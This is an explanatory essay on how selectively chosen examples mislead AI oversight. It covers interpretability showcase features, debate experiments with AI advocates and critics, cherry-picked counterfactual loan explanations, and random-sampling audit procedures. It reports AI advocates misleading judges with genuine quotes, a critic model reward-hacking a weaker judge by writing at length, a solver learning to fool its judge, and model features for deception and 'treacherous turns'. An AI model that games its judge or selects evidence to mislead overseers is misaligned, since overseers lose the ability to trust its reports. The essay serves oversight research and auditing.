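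Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial data from 3,200 known features, so they could check which ones an autoencoder had found. When some features were much more common than others, three of the four types of autoencoder recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, even though they reproduced 71% of the variation in the data. The fourth type recovered 43% of the features. All four mainly found the most common ones. An overseer looking for a rare but dangerous behaviour might therefore see thousands of convincing features, none of which represents that behaviour.

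In all these tests, the randomization left some structure intact. The random directions in BERT were taken from a trained model's activations, Heap and colleagues' random networks still processed real text, and Korznikov and colleagues' random features were computed from Gemma's learned activations. Top examples may well reflect that structure accurately, but they can't establish that the model learned the concept in the label or uses it to produce its outputs.

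Neither autoencoder study scored labels by their correlation with activation across all inputs, so it is unknown whether that stricter measure would separate trained features from random ones. Even a perfectly correlated label would describe only which inputs activate a feature. Oikarinen and colleagues note that testing claims about how a feature affects the model's output will require different methods.

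## How interpretability researchers choose the cases they publish

A researcher can publish a close study of only a few features, even if they label every feature correctly. To judge how well the method works in general, readers need to know how the researcher chose those features and whether the paper also reports on a broader sample.

### Features chosen because they are easy to check

In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at the AI developer Anthropic extracted 4,096 features from a tiny language model with a single layer of 512 neurons and studied four in detail. The four respond to Arabic script, Hebrew, DNA sequences, and base64, a way of writing computer data as text. The researchers describe these features as "cherry-picked to be easier to analyze". A short program can recognize Arabic letters, so they could check across millions of words whether the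 first feature responds to Arabic script. Arabic script makes up only 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the text on which the feature is active. A feature that responds to text about fantasy games could not be tested this way, because no simple program can recognize such text.

The researchers then looked at how clear the other features were. One of them scored 412 ranges of activation from 162 features and neurons, without knowing which were features and which were neurons. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. However, the rater belonged to the team, and the analysis left out 460 features that were active extremely rarely or never, some of which might matter to an overseer worried about rare behaviour. Readers can check the features themselves in a browser the team published, which can sort them at random.

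*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied the approach to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, and again began with four features, including one that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge and one that responds to brain science. The researchers chose these four because they have straightforward interpretations, and they warn that the four are not representative. They later compare 100 random features with 100 random neurons and find the features significantly more interpretable on average. That is a modest claim, since a feature can be clearer than a neuron and still be obscure. An overseer would learn more from the share of random features whose labels pass a fixed test.

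*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* argues that the name "Golden Gate Bridge feature" gives a false sense of security, because most of the text that activates the feature is unrelated to the bridge. Templeton and colleagues also report that weaker activations include other landmarks and bridges, but they argue that the strongest activations, nearly all of which concern the bridge, affect the model most. Both points can be true, just as the label "missed payments" fitted the strongest activations of the feature for apologies but few of the weaker ones.

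Another example, which Templeton and colleagues call "somewhat cherry-picked", shows that a method can work better on some prompts than on others. The model had to name the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. When the researchers ranked features by their estimated effect on the answer, they found features for the Los Angeles Lakers and California, which look like steps in the model's reasoning. On some other prompts, though they don't say how many, the same ranking turned up mainly features for the input or the answer, with no interesting steps in between.

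### Prompts chosen for circuit tracing

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, present a method for showing how features combine to produce a single answer. They first train a network that imitates part of each layer of the model, using features in place of neurons. For a given prompt, they then draw a graph with arrows from each active feature to the later features it influences:

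strength of the arrow from s to t = activation of s × weight from s to t

The sum of the arrows that point to a feature determines whether it becomes active.

In one example, the model completes the acronym in "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph shows features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" feeding into features that make the model output the first letter of each word. The organization is fictional, so the model is unlikely to have memorized the answer.

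The researchers have to choose what to show about each prompt as well as which prompts to show. Even for a short prompt, a full graph can have millions of arrows. An algorithm removes the least influential parts, which cuts the number of features and other nodes by a factor of ten and the share of behaviour explained by 20%. The reduced graph can still have tens of thousands of arrows, so the researchers simplify it further for publication and group similar features together. Because the graph describes an imitation of the model, they also alter features in the real model and check whether the effects match. The effects generally match, with some deviations.

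When the imitation runs by itself, its most likely next word matches that of a small 18-layer model on 50% of a random set of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues had restricted this set to prompts that the model got right with less than 80% confidence, to leave out "boring" words, so the rate on ordinary text could be different. This rate is easy to confuse with how often a person can make sense of the graph, but it measures only how often the outputs agree. A person might not understand the graph even when they do.

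The second rate is closer to what an overseer would want to know. When Anthropic's researchers applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, they got satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. If every prompt had an independent one-in-four chance of success, ten prompts picked in advance would all succeed about once in a million tries. A reader who sees ten clear case studies can therefore be confident that the researchers left out failures, and can estimate that they tried about 40 prompts. But the researchers chose the prompts and judged which results were satisfying, so an auditor with her own prompts might have more or less success.

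Even a successful graph is incomplete. In the blog post *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic acknowledges that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts. According to Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research, people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organizations have since replicated and extended the work. Replication makes it less likely that the results depend on one team's software or models, but researchers can't calculate a success rate unless they also count their failures.

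### Alarming examples

Researchers select frightening cases as well as flattering ones. Templeton and colleagues looked in Claude 3 Sonnet for features related to deception, bias, dangerous weapons and the pursuit of power. Because there were millions of features, they wrote prompts about each subject and checked which features were active. They often used several prompts and kept only the features that were active on all of them and inactive on a contrasting set. They had Claude write some of the prompts, such as those about AIs that pretend to be good.

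This search found features with labels such as "treacherous turns" and "biding time / hiding strength". The top examples for the second include lines about an army too weak to fight and a character who waits years for revenge. A model trained on many novels and film scripts would probably represent such ideas. Templeton and colleagues distinguish between knowing about lies, being capable of lying, and lying in the real world. They say the mere existence of these features shouldn't change anyone's view of how dangerous models are.

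The researchers also forced features to stay at unusually high values. When they set one related to hatred and slurs to 20 times its maximum activation, the model alternated between writing racist abuse and expressing disgust at it. The researchers compare this to forcing the model to do something it has been trained to resist. The experiment shows that the feature can influence what the model writes, but not that the model would write such things in normal use.

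System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, may also quote single alarming episodes from testing. Each quote shows that the model behaved that way at least once but, like any hand-picked failure, is little help in estimating how often. To estimate the frequency, an overseer needs to know how many transcripts the developer searched, how many similar episodes it found, and whether it designed the test to provoke them.

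### Objections to showcase examples

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argue that researchers too often assume that a single example represents the phenomenon it illustrates. A striking picture can make people feel they understand a network whether or not the picture is accurate, and a researcher who browses many pictures may unintentionally favour those that fit a hunch. Leavitt and Morcos advise readers and researchers to be more sceptical the more intuitive an example feels, and to show where it lies in the whole distribution. Bricken and colleagues do this for their Arabic feature, showing that Arabic script makes up 25% of the text that barely activates the feature and 98% of the text that activates it strongly.

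Leavitt and Morcos also consider merely showing that something exists to be weak evidence. Researchers once found a neuron that tracked whether a text's sentiment was positive or negative. Others later disabled it and found that the network could detect sentiment almost as well as before, perhaps because other neurons did the same job. A stronger hypothesis makes a prediction that could fail. If neurons that respond to curves are important, for example, disabling them should make the network worse at recognizing round objects, and disabling the most selective ones should do the most damage.

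Researchers can also easily find a convincing example by luck in a large network, just as an investment company with many funds will nearly always have a strong performer to advertise.

Some of this criticism comes from interpretability researchers themselves. Two of the researchers behind *Circuit Tracing* also co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025). The review, which doesn't necessarily reflect every author's views, calls it regrettably commonplace for researchers in the field to mistake hypotheses for conclusions. It recommends comparing interpretability tools with other methods on practical tasks that nobody has cherry-picked, and notes that such tests are still relatively uncommon. Without them, researchers may develop methods that perform well only in the best cases and on simple tasks.

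When researchers publish only their best explanations, a worse method can look better because its quality varies more. Suppose one method's explanations score 70 out of 100 on average, with a standard deviation of 5, and another's score 50, with a standard deviation of 15. Both sets of scores are roughly normal. If each team publishes the best of 100 explanations, the first team's will score about 83 and the second's about 88.

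Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that interpretability research has produced almost no practical benefit. Images that researchers generate to show what a neuron responds to often look strange and abstract unless someone has picked the clearest ones. They also describe a study of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, in which researchers spent months identifying a group of components involved in one task. The components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. In another test, sparse autoencoders were less effective than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

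They also object more generally that an explanation short enough for a person to understand has to leave out many unusual cases, which are often where the risks lie. This applies especially to showcase examples, since researchers pick them partly because they are easy to explain.

However, Hendrycks and Hiscott's list of disappointing methods is a selection too. It leaves out a study in which researchers replaced the curve-detecting parts of an image network with simple, hand-built ones. Sharkey and colleagues cite this study as a good test of an explanation. Hendrycks and Hiscott also recommend an alternative, representation engineering, which they present as their own line of research. Their examples show that several promising findings turned out to be incomplete or hard to use, but not how often this happens.

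### Averages that hide opposite effects

Reporting an average over many cases avoids the problem of a hand-picked example but can hide important differences between cases. *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis* describes two instances, one of which involves steering vectors, directions that researchers add to a model's internal activity to push its behaviour one way. On a set of questions about gun rights, the average effect increased smoothly as expected, but the effect varied between questions, and a significant fraction moved in the opposite direction.

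Suppose steering raises the probability of the intended answer by ten points on 70 questions and lowers it by ten points on the other 30. The average is a rise of four points, although no question changed by that amount. An overseer who saw only the average might conclude that steering has a weak but reliable effect, when it has a strong effect that is in the wrong direction on 30% of the questions.

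The other example comes from a standard test in which the model completes a sentence like "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to". A feature seemed important for the whole task, but it mattered only when the repeated name came first, as John does here. This didn't show in the overall average, but someone who studied a few sentences of each kind could have noticed it.

The note recommends reporting the variance of an effect next to its average. Readers can see from a large variance that cases differ, but not why. Researchers who try enough explanations will eventually find one that fits by chance, so they would need to test it on new cases.

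### What a chosen case can establish

One case is enough to disprove a general claim. The Arabic feature, for example, would be a counterexample to the claim that researchers could find everything a model represents by examining its neurons one at a time. Bricken and colleagues searched every neuron's top 20 examples for Arabic script and found only one example, from a single neuron. They also trained a second model from a different random starting point and found a very similar feature there, so the first was probably not a fluke. They chose the feature because it was easy to analyse, but that doesn't affect this argument.

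A chosen case can also suggest a hypothesis, which researchers can then try to disprove with further cases. Templeton and colleagues noticed a feature that responded when a programmer had misspelled a variable as "rihgt". The feature stayed inactive on misspelled English prose, so it didn't detect typing mistakes in general. It responded to similar mistakes in two other programming languages, so it wasn't specific to Python, and it responded to division by zero, so it wasn't limited to spelling. When the researchers forced the feature to be active on correct code, the model predicted an error message. They chose each test because it could have ruled out an explanation, which makes the tests more informative than extra top-activating examples.

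The same feature supports some claims much better than others.

| Claim | Is this case enough? | What else an overseer would need |
|---|---|---|
| The model has a feature that responds to several kinds of coding error | Yes | – |
| The feature can change what the model writes | Yes, on the prompts tested | – |
| The feature responds to every kind of coding error | No | Errors that someone collected without looking at the feature |
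| Most features are this easy to understand | No | A random sample of features |
| The method usually finds such features | No | A count of all attempts, including failures |
| The model often writes faulty code | No | A sample of its ordinary output |

On the third claim, Templeton and colleagues say they haven't shown that the feature covers all coding errors, and they suspect that many other features represent different kinds of error.

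Teaching is another reason to choose cases. Mann (2024), in *Understanding via exemplification in XAI*, compares explanations of image classifiers to pictures of birds. A photograph of a robin may show an unusual bird, in poor light, next to other species. A drawing in a field guide shows a typical robin, emphasizes its red breast and leaves out the clutter. Mann calls examples like the drawing exemplars and examples like the photograph samples. By "sample" she means an example that is easy to misread, not a random draw from a population. She argues that exemplars help people understand better why a classifier puts certain images in a class.

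Mann's argument is consistent with the case against cherry-picking, because people can learn to recognize something from an exemplar without learning how common it is. Mann also requires that an exemplar have a clear scope. Someone who sees a picture of a red-breasted robin needs to know whether it represents all images in the class, typical ones or only a minority. They can't tell from the picture alone, because the answer depends on how someone chose or made it. For example, if developers trained a skin-cancer classifier mostly on images of light-skinned people, users may need to know that an exemplar of a melanoma might not reflect how the classifier treats darker skin.

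Mann considers the objection that nobody can choose a good exemplar without already understanding the classifier. She replies that experts can use examples to pass on what they know, but researchers can also learn something new from examples, as long as the procedure for producing them is reliable. In interpretability research, that reliability is often in dispute. A field-guide artist can check a drawing against thousands of birds that other people have already identified, but a researcher who publishes the first clear picture of a feature usually has no such collection.

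## Cases chosen by a critic and explanations chosen by a provider

Researchers usually publish a clear example to help readers understand something. Critics and providers have more at stake in the overseer's verdict. A critic looks for cases where the system fails. A provider, such as the bank, chooses which of several possible explanations of a decision to give the overseer.

### What a search for failures can establish

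Suppose a critic shows the auditor that the loan model approved an application with a forged payslip. Like any hand-picked failure, this proves that the model can make the mistake but not how often it does. Counting the critic's attempts doesn't show how often either. If the critic forged 40 payslips and the model accepted ten, the failure rate among those forgeries is 25%, but the rate among the bank's two million applications depends on how many real applicants forge payslips and how well they do it.

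A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret, because its value depends on whether the searcher would have found a fault that was there. If the auditor gives the fault a probability p beforehand, and the search had a probability d of finding it if it exists, a failed search should change her estimate to

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that the model has a fault affecting one application in 1,000. The fault would occur only among people who recently moved to the country. They make up 2% of applicants, and the model would mishandle one in 20 of their applications.

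| Search that finds nothing | Chance of finding the fault if it exists | Her estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random applications | 10% | 48% |
| 1,000 random applications | 63% | 27% |
| 100 applications from recent arrivals | 99% | 0.6% |
| 1,000 applications, none from recent arrivals | 0% | 50% |

A searcher who knows where to look gets more from 100 files than another gets from 1,000 random ones. But reading more files doesn't help if the bank withholds those of recent arrivals. The figures also assume that the searcher recognizes the fault whenever she sees it. If she overlooked it half the time, she would have to read about twice as many files for the same result.

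### Pixels chosen by two opponents

Some AI safety researchers hope critics can help people oversee systems that know more than they do. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes that two AI systems argue for different answers while a person judges which is right. When there is too much evidence for the judge to take in, each side reveals small parts of it.

They tested a version of this on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small image classifier that saw only four or six pixels of each image. The researchers trained it on randomly chosen nonblank pixels. Two programs then saw the whole image, and one had to argue for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. The programs took turns revealing a pixel to the judge, and neither could lie about a pixel's value.

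| How the pixels were chosen | Judge's accuracy, six pixels | Judge's accuracy, four pixels |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 59.4% | 48.2% |
| By two opponents, with the liar free to change its claim | 74.4% | 59.7% |
| By two opponents, with the liar's claim fixed in advance | 88.9% | 85.2% |

With fixed claims, the judge only had to compare two digits instead of ten, which seems much easier. The researchers offset this by playing nine games per image, one for each possible lie, and counting the image as a loss if any lie succeeded. Fixing the claim matters because a liar who hasn't committed to a digit can choose whichever wrong answer fits the revealed pixels.

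In most of the successful lies, the player claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect this is because players could reveal only pixels with ink in them. An honest player could have refuted an 8 by pointing to a blank spot where an 8 would have a line, but the rules didn't allow it. An auditor who reads only what is in a loan file similarly has difficulty noticing what is missing.

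The experiment compared two choosers only with random selection. A forum post, *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2*, compares two choosers with one, using images divided into 36 cells, of which the judge sees four. A lone chooser names an answer and shows the four cells that make the judge most confident in it. When the judge had trained on random cells, the lone chooser's answers became less accurate the harder it searched for persuasive cells, by 3 to 23 points across six sets of images. Accuracy held up much better when an opponent chose half of the cells, but it was never more than about three points above what the judge could achieve by averaging its verdicts over every possible set of four cells.

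The opponent's advantage disappeared when the judge instead trained on the cells that the choosers picked. On handwritten digits, the judge was right 94.4% of the time with a lone chooser and at most 94.1% with two opponents. A judge that has learned how a chooser selects evidence can allow for it, as an auditor can if she knows the bank's selection rule. However, this judge learned from many images with known answers, and an auditor seldom has that many cases with known answers.

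### One advocate or two

Studies with written arguments also find that a lone advocate can mislead a judge using only genuine evidence. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked judges to choose between two answers to questions about science-fiction stories they couldn't read. AI advocates could read and quote the stories, and software marked the quotes that matched the text. A lone advocate argued for the wrong answer half the time.

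| What the judge saw | Human judges correct | AI judges correct |
|---|---|---|
| The question and two answers | 60% | 48% |
| Arguments and quotes from one advocate | 78% | 54% |
| Arguments and quotes from two opposed advocates | 88% | 76% |

The arguments had the same total length limit in both conditions, so reading more text doesn't explain why judges did better with two advocates. The researchers expected people who could read the whole story to score at least 89%, so human judges lost little by seeing only what two opponents chose to quote.

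Khan and colleagues read the transcripts of every case that a human judge got wrong. When there was only one advocate, the most common problem was that it argued for the wrong answer and the judge failed to draw the key quotes out of it. When there were two, the most common problem was that the advocate for the right answer argued weakly, usually because it had picked poor quotes. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes similar results from an earlier study by Michael and others, in which many judges went wrong because a lone human advocate obscured the relevant evidence.

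The difference grew when the advocates were more skilful. To make them so, the researchers generated several versions of each argument and kept the one that another model rated most persuasive. This made AI judges less accurate with a lone advocate but more accurate with two. *Confirmation bias* (2025), which reviews these experiments, reports that judges agree more often with a stronger lone advocate, whether or not it is right.

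The benefit of a second advocate depends on what the judge can see without help. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested AI judges on nine tasks and found that they did better with two advocates than with one on every task. But where the answer lay in an article, judges who read the article themselves did better than those who relied on advocates. On tasks without a hidden article, such as mathematics, judges did little or no better with two advocates than alone.

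In most of these experiments the researchers told the lone advocate which side to take, so it was a worse guide than a system that tries to be right. Kenton and colleagues also looked at cases where the advocate argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. On tasks with a hidden article, it chose correctly 88% of the time, but judges found it about as convincing when it was wrong as when it was right. A judge who always agreed with such an advocate would be right 88% of the time and catch none of its errors. With an opponent, judges caught more wrong answers but also rejected more right ones.

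People who already have an opinion may also benefit from hearing two sides. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after they read a debate, but went from 61.4% to 60.0% after they heard from a single advocate. Among people with mainstream scientific views, the single advocate reduced accuracy from 63.4% to 55.9%. The single advocate also tended to make people more confident, whether or not they were right.

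Carro, Mester and colleagues (*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, 2026) found a similar pattern for little-known scientific and technological developments. About half of their participants started with a false belief about the topic. After a debate, the share who chose the correct one of two statements rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is only somewhat better than guessing. A lone advocate made no significant difference (51.3% before and 48.8% after). The five experiments had only about 100 participants each (507 in total), so the nine-point gap between the final scores for debate and a lone advocate could easily be due to chance. The stronger evidence for debate is that people improved on their own earlier answers.

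Early studies disagreed about whether debate helps. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that one team found no benefit from short debates, while another found a benefit using questions from the same collection. The second team gave three possible reasons: its debates were longer, its judges couldn't read the story, and the judges could ask questions. Khan and colleagues later found that letting human judges ask questions made no difference, and Kenton and colleagues found the same for extra rounds of argument. The most likely explanation is therefore that the second team's judges couldn't read the story. An auditor who has read fifteen files out of two million is in much the same position, so she could gain a lot from a critic who has read the rest.

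### Checking the critic

The critic has to be good at finding errors. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one AI model solved programming or logic problems, and another acted as critic. The critic could agree with a solution, so it did not have to invent objections. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct.

In three of the five combinations of models they tested, the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. The other two showed no benefit. In those, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge relied on the critic's opinion and checked the solutions much less often. Five combinations are too few to establish a general rule, but the result fits the arithmetic of failed searches. An auditor who stops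 checking because an unskilled critic found no problem may be worse off than one without a critic.

Critics can also report faults that don't exist. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticize solutions, and rewarded the critic when a weaker AI judge rejected a solution. In preliminary runs, the critic learned to write at great length because this swayed the judge, which then rejected solutions to almost every problem, presumably including many correct ones. After the researchers limited criticisms to 150 words, the best accuracy on new problems was 74.7% when training with a critic and 72.6% without one. Accuracy also held up longer with a critic because the solver was slower to learn to fool the judge. The researchers acknowledge that the limit can also prevent a critic from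 fully explaining a complicated objection.

### Several true explanations of one refusal

A provider can shape the auditor's impression even if she picks the case herself. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, study a provider who can choose among many counterfactuals for the same decision. They define cherry-picking relative to a specification, which lists the models and methods that may produce explanations and a criterion for ranking the results, including a rule for breaking ties. For a case x, an explanation e is cherry-picked if

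rank of e among all explanations the specification allows for x > 1

By this definition, any explanation other than the top-ranked one is cherry-picked, whatever the provider's motive. This includes a second-best explanation that a bank reports because of a software bug.

In their example, a bank refuses a loan to a 30-year-old woman who earns €25,000 and has a temporary contract. The bank finds five sets of changes that would each have led to approval.

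| | Income | Gender | Contract | Age | Features changed | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | €25,000 | Woman | Temporary | 30 | – | – |
| e1 | €28,000 | Man | Temporary | 30 | 2 | 1.044 |
| e2 | €30,000 | Woman | Permanent | 35 | 3 | 1.500 |
| e3 | €26,000 | Woman | Permanent | 31 | 3 | 1.025 |
| e4 | €35,000 | Man | Temporary | 32 | 3 | 1.470 |
| e5 | €30,000 | Man | Permanent | 35 | 4 | 1.803 |

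If the bank prefers explanations that change the fewest features, e1 ranks first. According to e1, the applicant would have been approved if she had been a man and had earned €3,000 more. Unless the extra income would have been enough by itself, this reveals that the model uses gender.

The bank could also rank explanations by distance. To calculate it, Hinns and colleagues rescale income and age so that the lowest value in the table is 0 and the highest is 1, and count a change of gender or contract as 1. They then square the changes, add them up and take the square root:

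distance of e1 = √(0.3² + 1²) = 1.044

distance of e3 = √(0.1² + 1² + 0.2²) = 1.025

Now e3 ranks first. According to e3, the applicant would have been approved if she had a permanent contract, earned €1,000 more and were one year older. A bank that wants to avoid mentioning gender can therefore look at all five explanations, report e3, and say afterwards that it ranks explanations by distance. Both criteria are standard, so the claim would sound reasonable. The bank has the same advantage as the liar in the digit experiment who could choose a claim after seeing the pixels.

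The choice of distance doesn't fully determine which explanation ranks first. If the bank rescaled income over a range of €20,000 instead of €10,000, the distances would be 1.011 for e1 and 1.021 for e3, and the explanation that mentions gender would rank first again.

All five explanations are true, and e3 may be the most useful to the applicant, who can look for a permanent job but can't change her sex. An auditor checking for discrimination needs e1. Choosing among explanations is therefore not always dishonest, and its effect depends on whether the provider and the person receiving the explanation want the same thing. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, by Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou, notes that having a choice of explanations can help data scientists debug their own company's model. A bank's interests differ from those of an applicant who suspects discrimination. The paper lists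 avoiding liability, promoting the provider's beliefs and increasing profit as reasons to pick a convenient explanation, and it warns that providers can game explanation methods in other ways too.

### What an auditor can detect

Hinns and colleagues consider three levels of access. With full access, the auditor receives the stated models, methods and ranking criterion, along with the code and the random seeds, which are numbers that let her repeat a partly random calculation exactly. With partial access, she lacks some of this, such as the model, which may be private, or the seeds. At the lowest level she has only the explanations, like refused applicants who compare their letters.

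Even full access covers only what the provider says it did. If the bank tried 50 seeds and disclosed 10, the auditor can reproduce the results for those 10 without learning about the other 40.

The researchers demonstrated the problem with real data on people's incomes. A simulated provider generated ten counterfactuals for each case and avoided those that changed a person's sex, marital status or relationship. When the provider claimed to rank by distance, an auditor who repeated the calculation for ten cases could see that some of the reported explanations weren't the best available. When it claimed to prefer the fewest changes, the auditor could find no such discrepancy in the same ten cases. The number of changes is a small whole number, so many explanations tie, and the provider could often find one that left out the sensitive features without ranking lower.

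The auditor checked 100 cases and found eight in which a better explanation existed. She could identify them only because she had all ten counterfactuals for each case. If 8% of all cases would expose the provider, a random audit of ten cases would miss the problem 43% of the time, and she would need to check 36 to have a 95% chance of finding it.

Without the seeds, an auditor might instead check whether the explanations are unusually poor on average. Hinns and colleagues compared 100 pairs of runs, each averaged over 500 cases. One run in each pair could change any feature, and the other could change only the non-sensitive ones. In 25 of the 100 pairs, the restricted run needed fewer changes than the unrestricted one. The software stops at the first set of changes that works, so a restriction can lead it to a simpler explanation by luck. An auditor who relied on average quality would therefore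 often suspect the wrong provider.

An auditor who sees only explanations can prove cherry-picking by finding a single better one, but to rule it out she would have to check every explanation the provider could have produced. The researchers consider this infeasible in almost all realistic situations. The exception is when she knows the model is simple. Suppose a bank says it uses a linear score, in which extra income always pushes the decision in the same direction. If the bank tells one applicant that she needed to earn more and another that he needed to earn less, no linear score could have produced both explanations.

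The experiments used one dataset and mostly one program for generating counterfactuals, so the figures could be quite different with other data or programs. But the problem of undisclosed attempts doesn't depend on the dataset. Someone who repeats the calculation can confirm that the bank's explanation follows from its stated method, but can't tell from this whether the bank chose the method before seeing the results.

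An auditor can still find out whether the model uses gender without proving that the bank hid it. If she can run the model herself, she can take 1,000 random refused applications, change only the gender and count how many decisions change. Thirty changed decisions would prove that the model responds to gender and give her an estimate of how often this affects refused applicants. The test would miss discrimination through features correlated with gender, such as a career break. If she can't run the model, she depends on rules that limit the bank's choices before it sees any explanations. Hinns and colleagues recommend putting more effort into such rules than into detecting cherry-picking afterwards.

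## Procedures that resist flattering samples

An auditor can rarely prove afterwards that a bank picked its cases or explanations to suit itself, so she does better to agree with the bank beforehand on how to pick them. The agreement needs six steps, in this order:

1. Define the population. The two sides write down which decisions count, such as every application the model decided last year, including those that loan officers later overruled. Without a definition, the bank can leave out embarrassing decisions on the grounds that they were tests or exceptions.
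2. Freeze the model and the explanation method. The bank records the model's version, the program that generates explanations, its random seeds, and the rule for ranking explanations and breaking ties. Otherwise it can repair the model just for the audit, or produce several explanations and then find a rule that favours the one it likes.
3. Commit to a list. The bank numbers the decisions and publishes a hash of the list, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Applicants' details stay private, but the bank can't swap a bad decision for a good one once it knows which numbers have come up.
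4. Draw at random, with a seed the bank can't choose. A bank that picks its own seed can try many and keep the draw that looks best.
5. Explain every drawn case. If the bank may skip cases with unclear explanations, the explanation method will look more reliable than it is. A case that the method can't explain counts as a failure of the method.
6. Publish the failures and the denominator. "Two failures" means little until readers know whether the auditor read 20 cases or 2,000. The bank also has to announce each audit before the draw, or it could run five and publish the best.

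The list also needs checking, because a decision missing from it can't be selected. The auditor can find decisions in another source, such as refusal letters that applicants have kept, and see whether the list includes them. If the bank has left out 5% of its decisions, and the omitted decisions are as common among the letters as elsewhere, checking 60 letters gives a 95% chance of finding at least one omission.

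An auditor should settle the explanation method first, because fixing a seed is not enough to freeze it. When Hinns and colleagues generated counterfactuals for the income data, switching to another method within the same software changed the results more than changing the counterfactual seed, which in turn mattered more than retraining the model with a new seed. They also regard frequent ties as a sign that the ranking rule is too coarse, so the auditor should ask for a rule that seldom produces them.

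### Rolling dice for the seed

A bank that chooses its own random seed can make even a large random sample useless. Suppose the model is right 80% of the time and the auditor will read 60 cases. The chance that a random sample contains only correct decisions is 0.8⁶⁰, or about one in 650,000. A computer can try that many seeds quickly, so a bank that knows which decisions were correct could find such a sample and truthfully report that a standard random-number program had picked it.

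Colorado's election audits, run in this form since 2017, show how to prevent flattering samples. After an election, each county lists its stored paper ballots. In most counties, the voting machines also export a record of how they read each ballot, and officials calculate a hash of that file. After these steps are complete, people at a public meeting roll ten-sided dice to produce a 20-digit seed. Software uses the seed to generate a list of ballots, and election workers fetch those ballots and compare them with the machines' records. If they find too many discrepancies, they examine more ballots and may eventually count all of them by hand.

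Anyone with the seed can repeat the calculation and check that the workers fetched the right ballots. The dice also protect the officials from a hostile auditor, who might otherwise search for a seed that made the machines look bad. But the dice would achieve little if a county could still edit its records after the roll, so the list has to come before it.

A bank and an auditor could use dice and a spreadsheet to pick loan files at random, as election workers do with ballots. Checking the files would be harder than checking ballots, because a paper ballot shows how the voter marked it, while experts may read a loan file and still disagree about whether the refusal was right.

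### How many cases to draw

If a system fails at a rate p, the probability that n random cases contain no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20. If the true failure rate were above the bound, a sample without failures would occur less than 5% of the time.

| Random cases | Upper bound with no failures | Upper bound with one failure | Chance of catching a fault that affects 1 case in 1,000 |
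|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 18% | 28% | 1.5% |
| 60 | 5% | 8% | 6% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.6% | 26% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.16% | 95% |

An auditor who reads fifteen random cases and finds nothing wrong can rule out a failure rate above 18%, but cannot rule out a rate of 10%. The size of the population hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample, so 300 cases give the same bound for two million decisions as for twenty thousand.

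The auditor must define failure before the sample is drawn. It could be a wrong decision, an explanation that fails a faithfulness test, or either. If she would overlook half of the failures, finding none in 300 cases supports an upper bound on the failure rate of about 2%, not 1%.

A model can do serious harm even if its failure rate is low. A bound of 1% still allows up to 20,000 bad decisions among two million. Suppose the model has a fault that affects one application in 10,000 and leads the bank to wrongly take people's homes. The fault would harm 200 people a year, but a random sample of 300 cases would have only a 3% chance of including any of them. To bound the rate at one in 10,000, the auditor would have to read 30,000 files.

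To find faults like this, she also needs a targeted search for forged documents, unusual applicants or whatever else she has reason to worry about. She should report its results separately from those of the random sample. If she finds three failures in 300 random cases and 25 in 100 cases that a critic designed, the pooled rate of 28 in 400, or 7%, describes neither the bank's ordinary decisions nor the critic's cases.

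### Studying hard cases without misjudging the average

Random samples spend much of the auditor's time on easy cases. She can avoid this by dividing the population into groups, drawing a set number at random from each, and weighting the results by group size, which statisticians call stratified sampling. In the population of 1,000 loan decisions, with its 200 high-confidence, 500 medium-confidence and 300 low-confidence decisions, she might draw 100 cases like this:

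| Model's confidence | Decisions | Cases drawn | Correct | Decisions each case stands for | Estimated correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 200 | 20 | 19 | 10 | 190 |
| Medium | 500 | 20 | 17 | 25 | 425 |
| Low | 300 | 60 | 36 | 5 | 180 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 72 | – | 795 |

The raw score is 72% because more than half of the cases came from the group where the model does worst. The weighted estimate is 0.2 × 95% + 0.5 × 85% + 0.3 × 60% = 79.5%, close to the true accuracy of 80%. Researchers who rate feature labels use importance sampling to correct for uneven selection in the same way.

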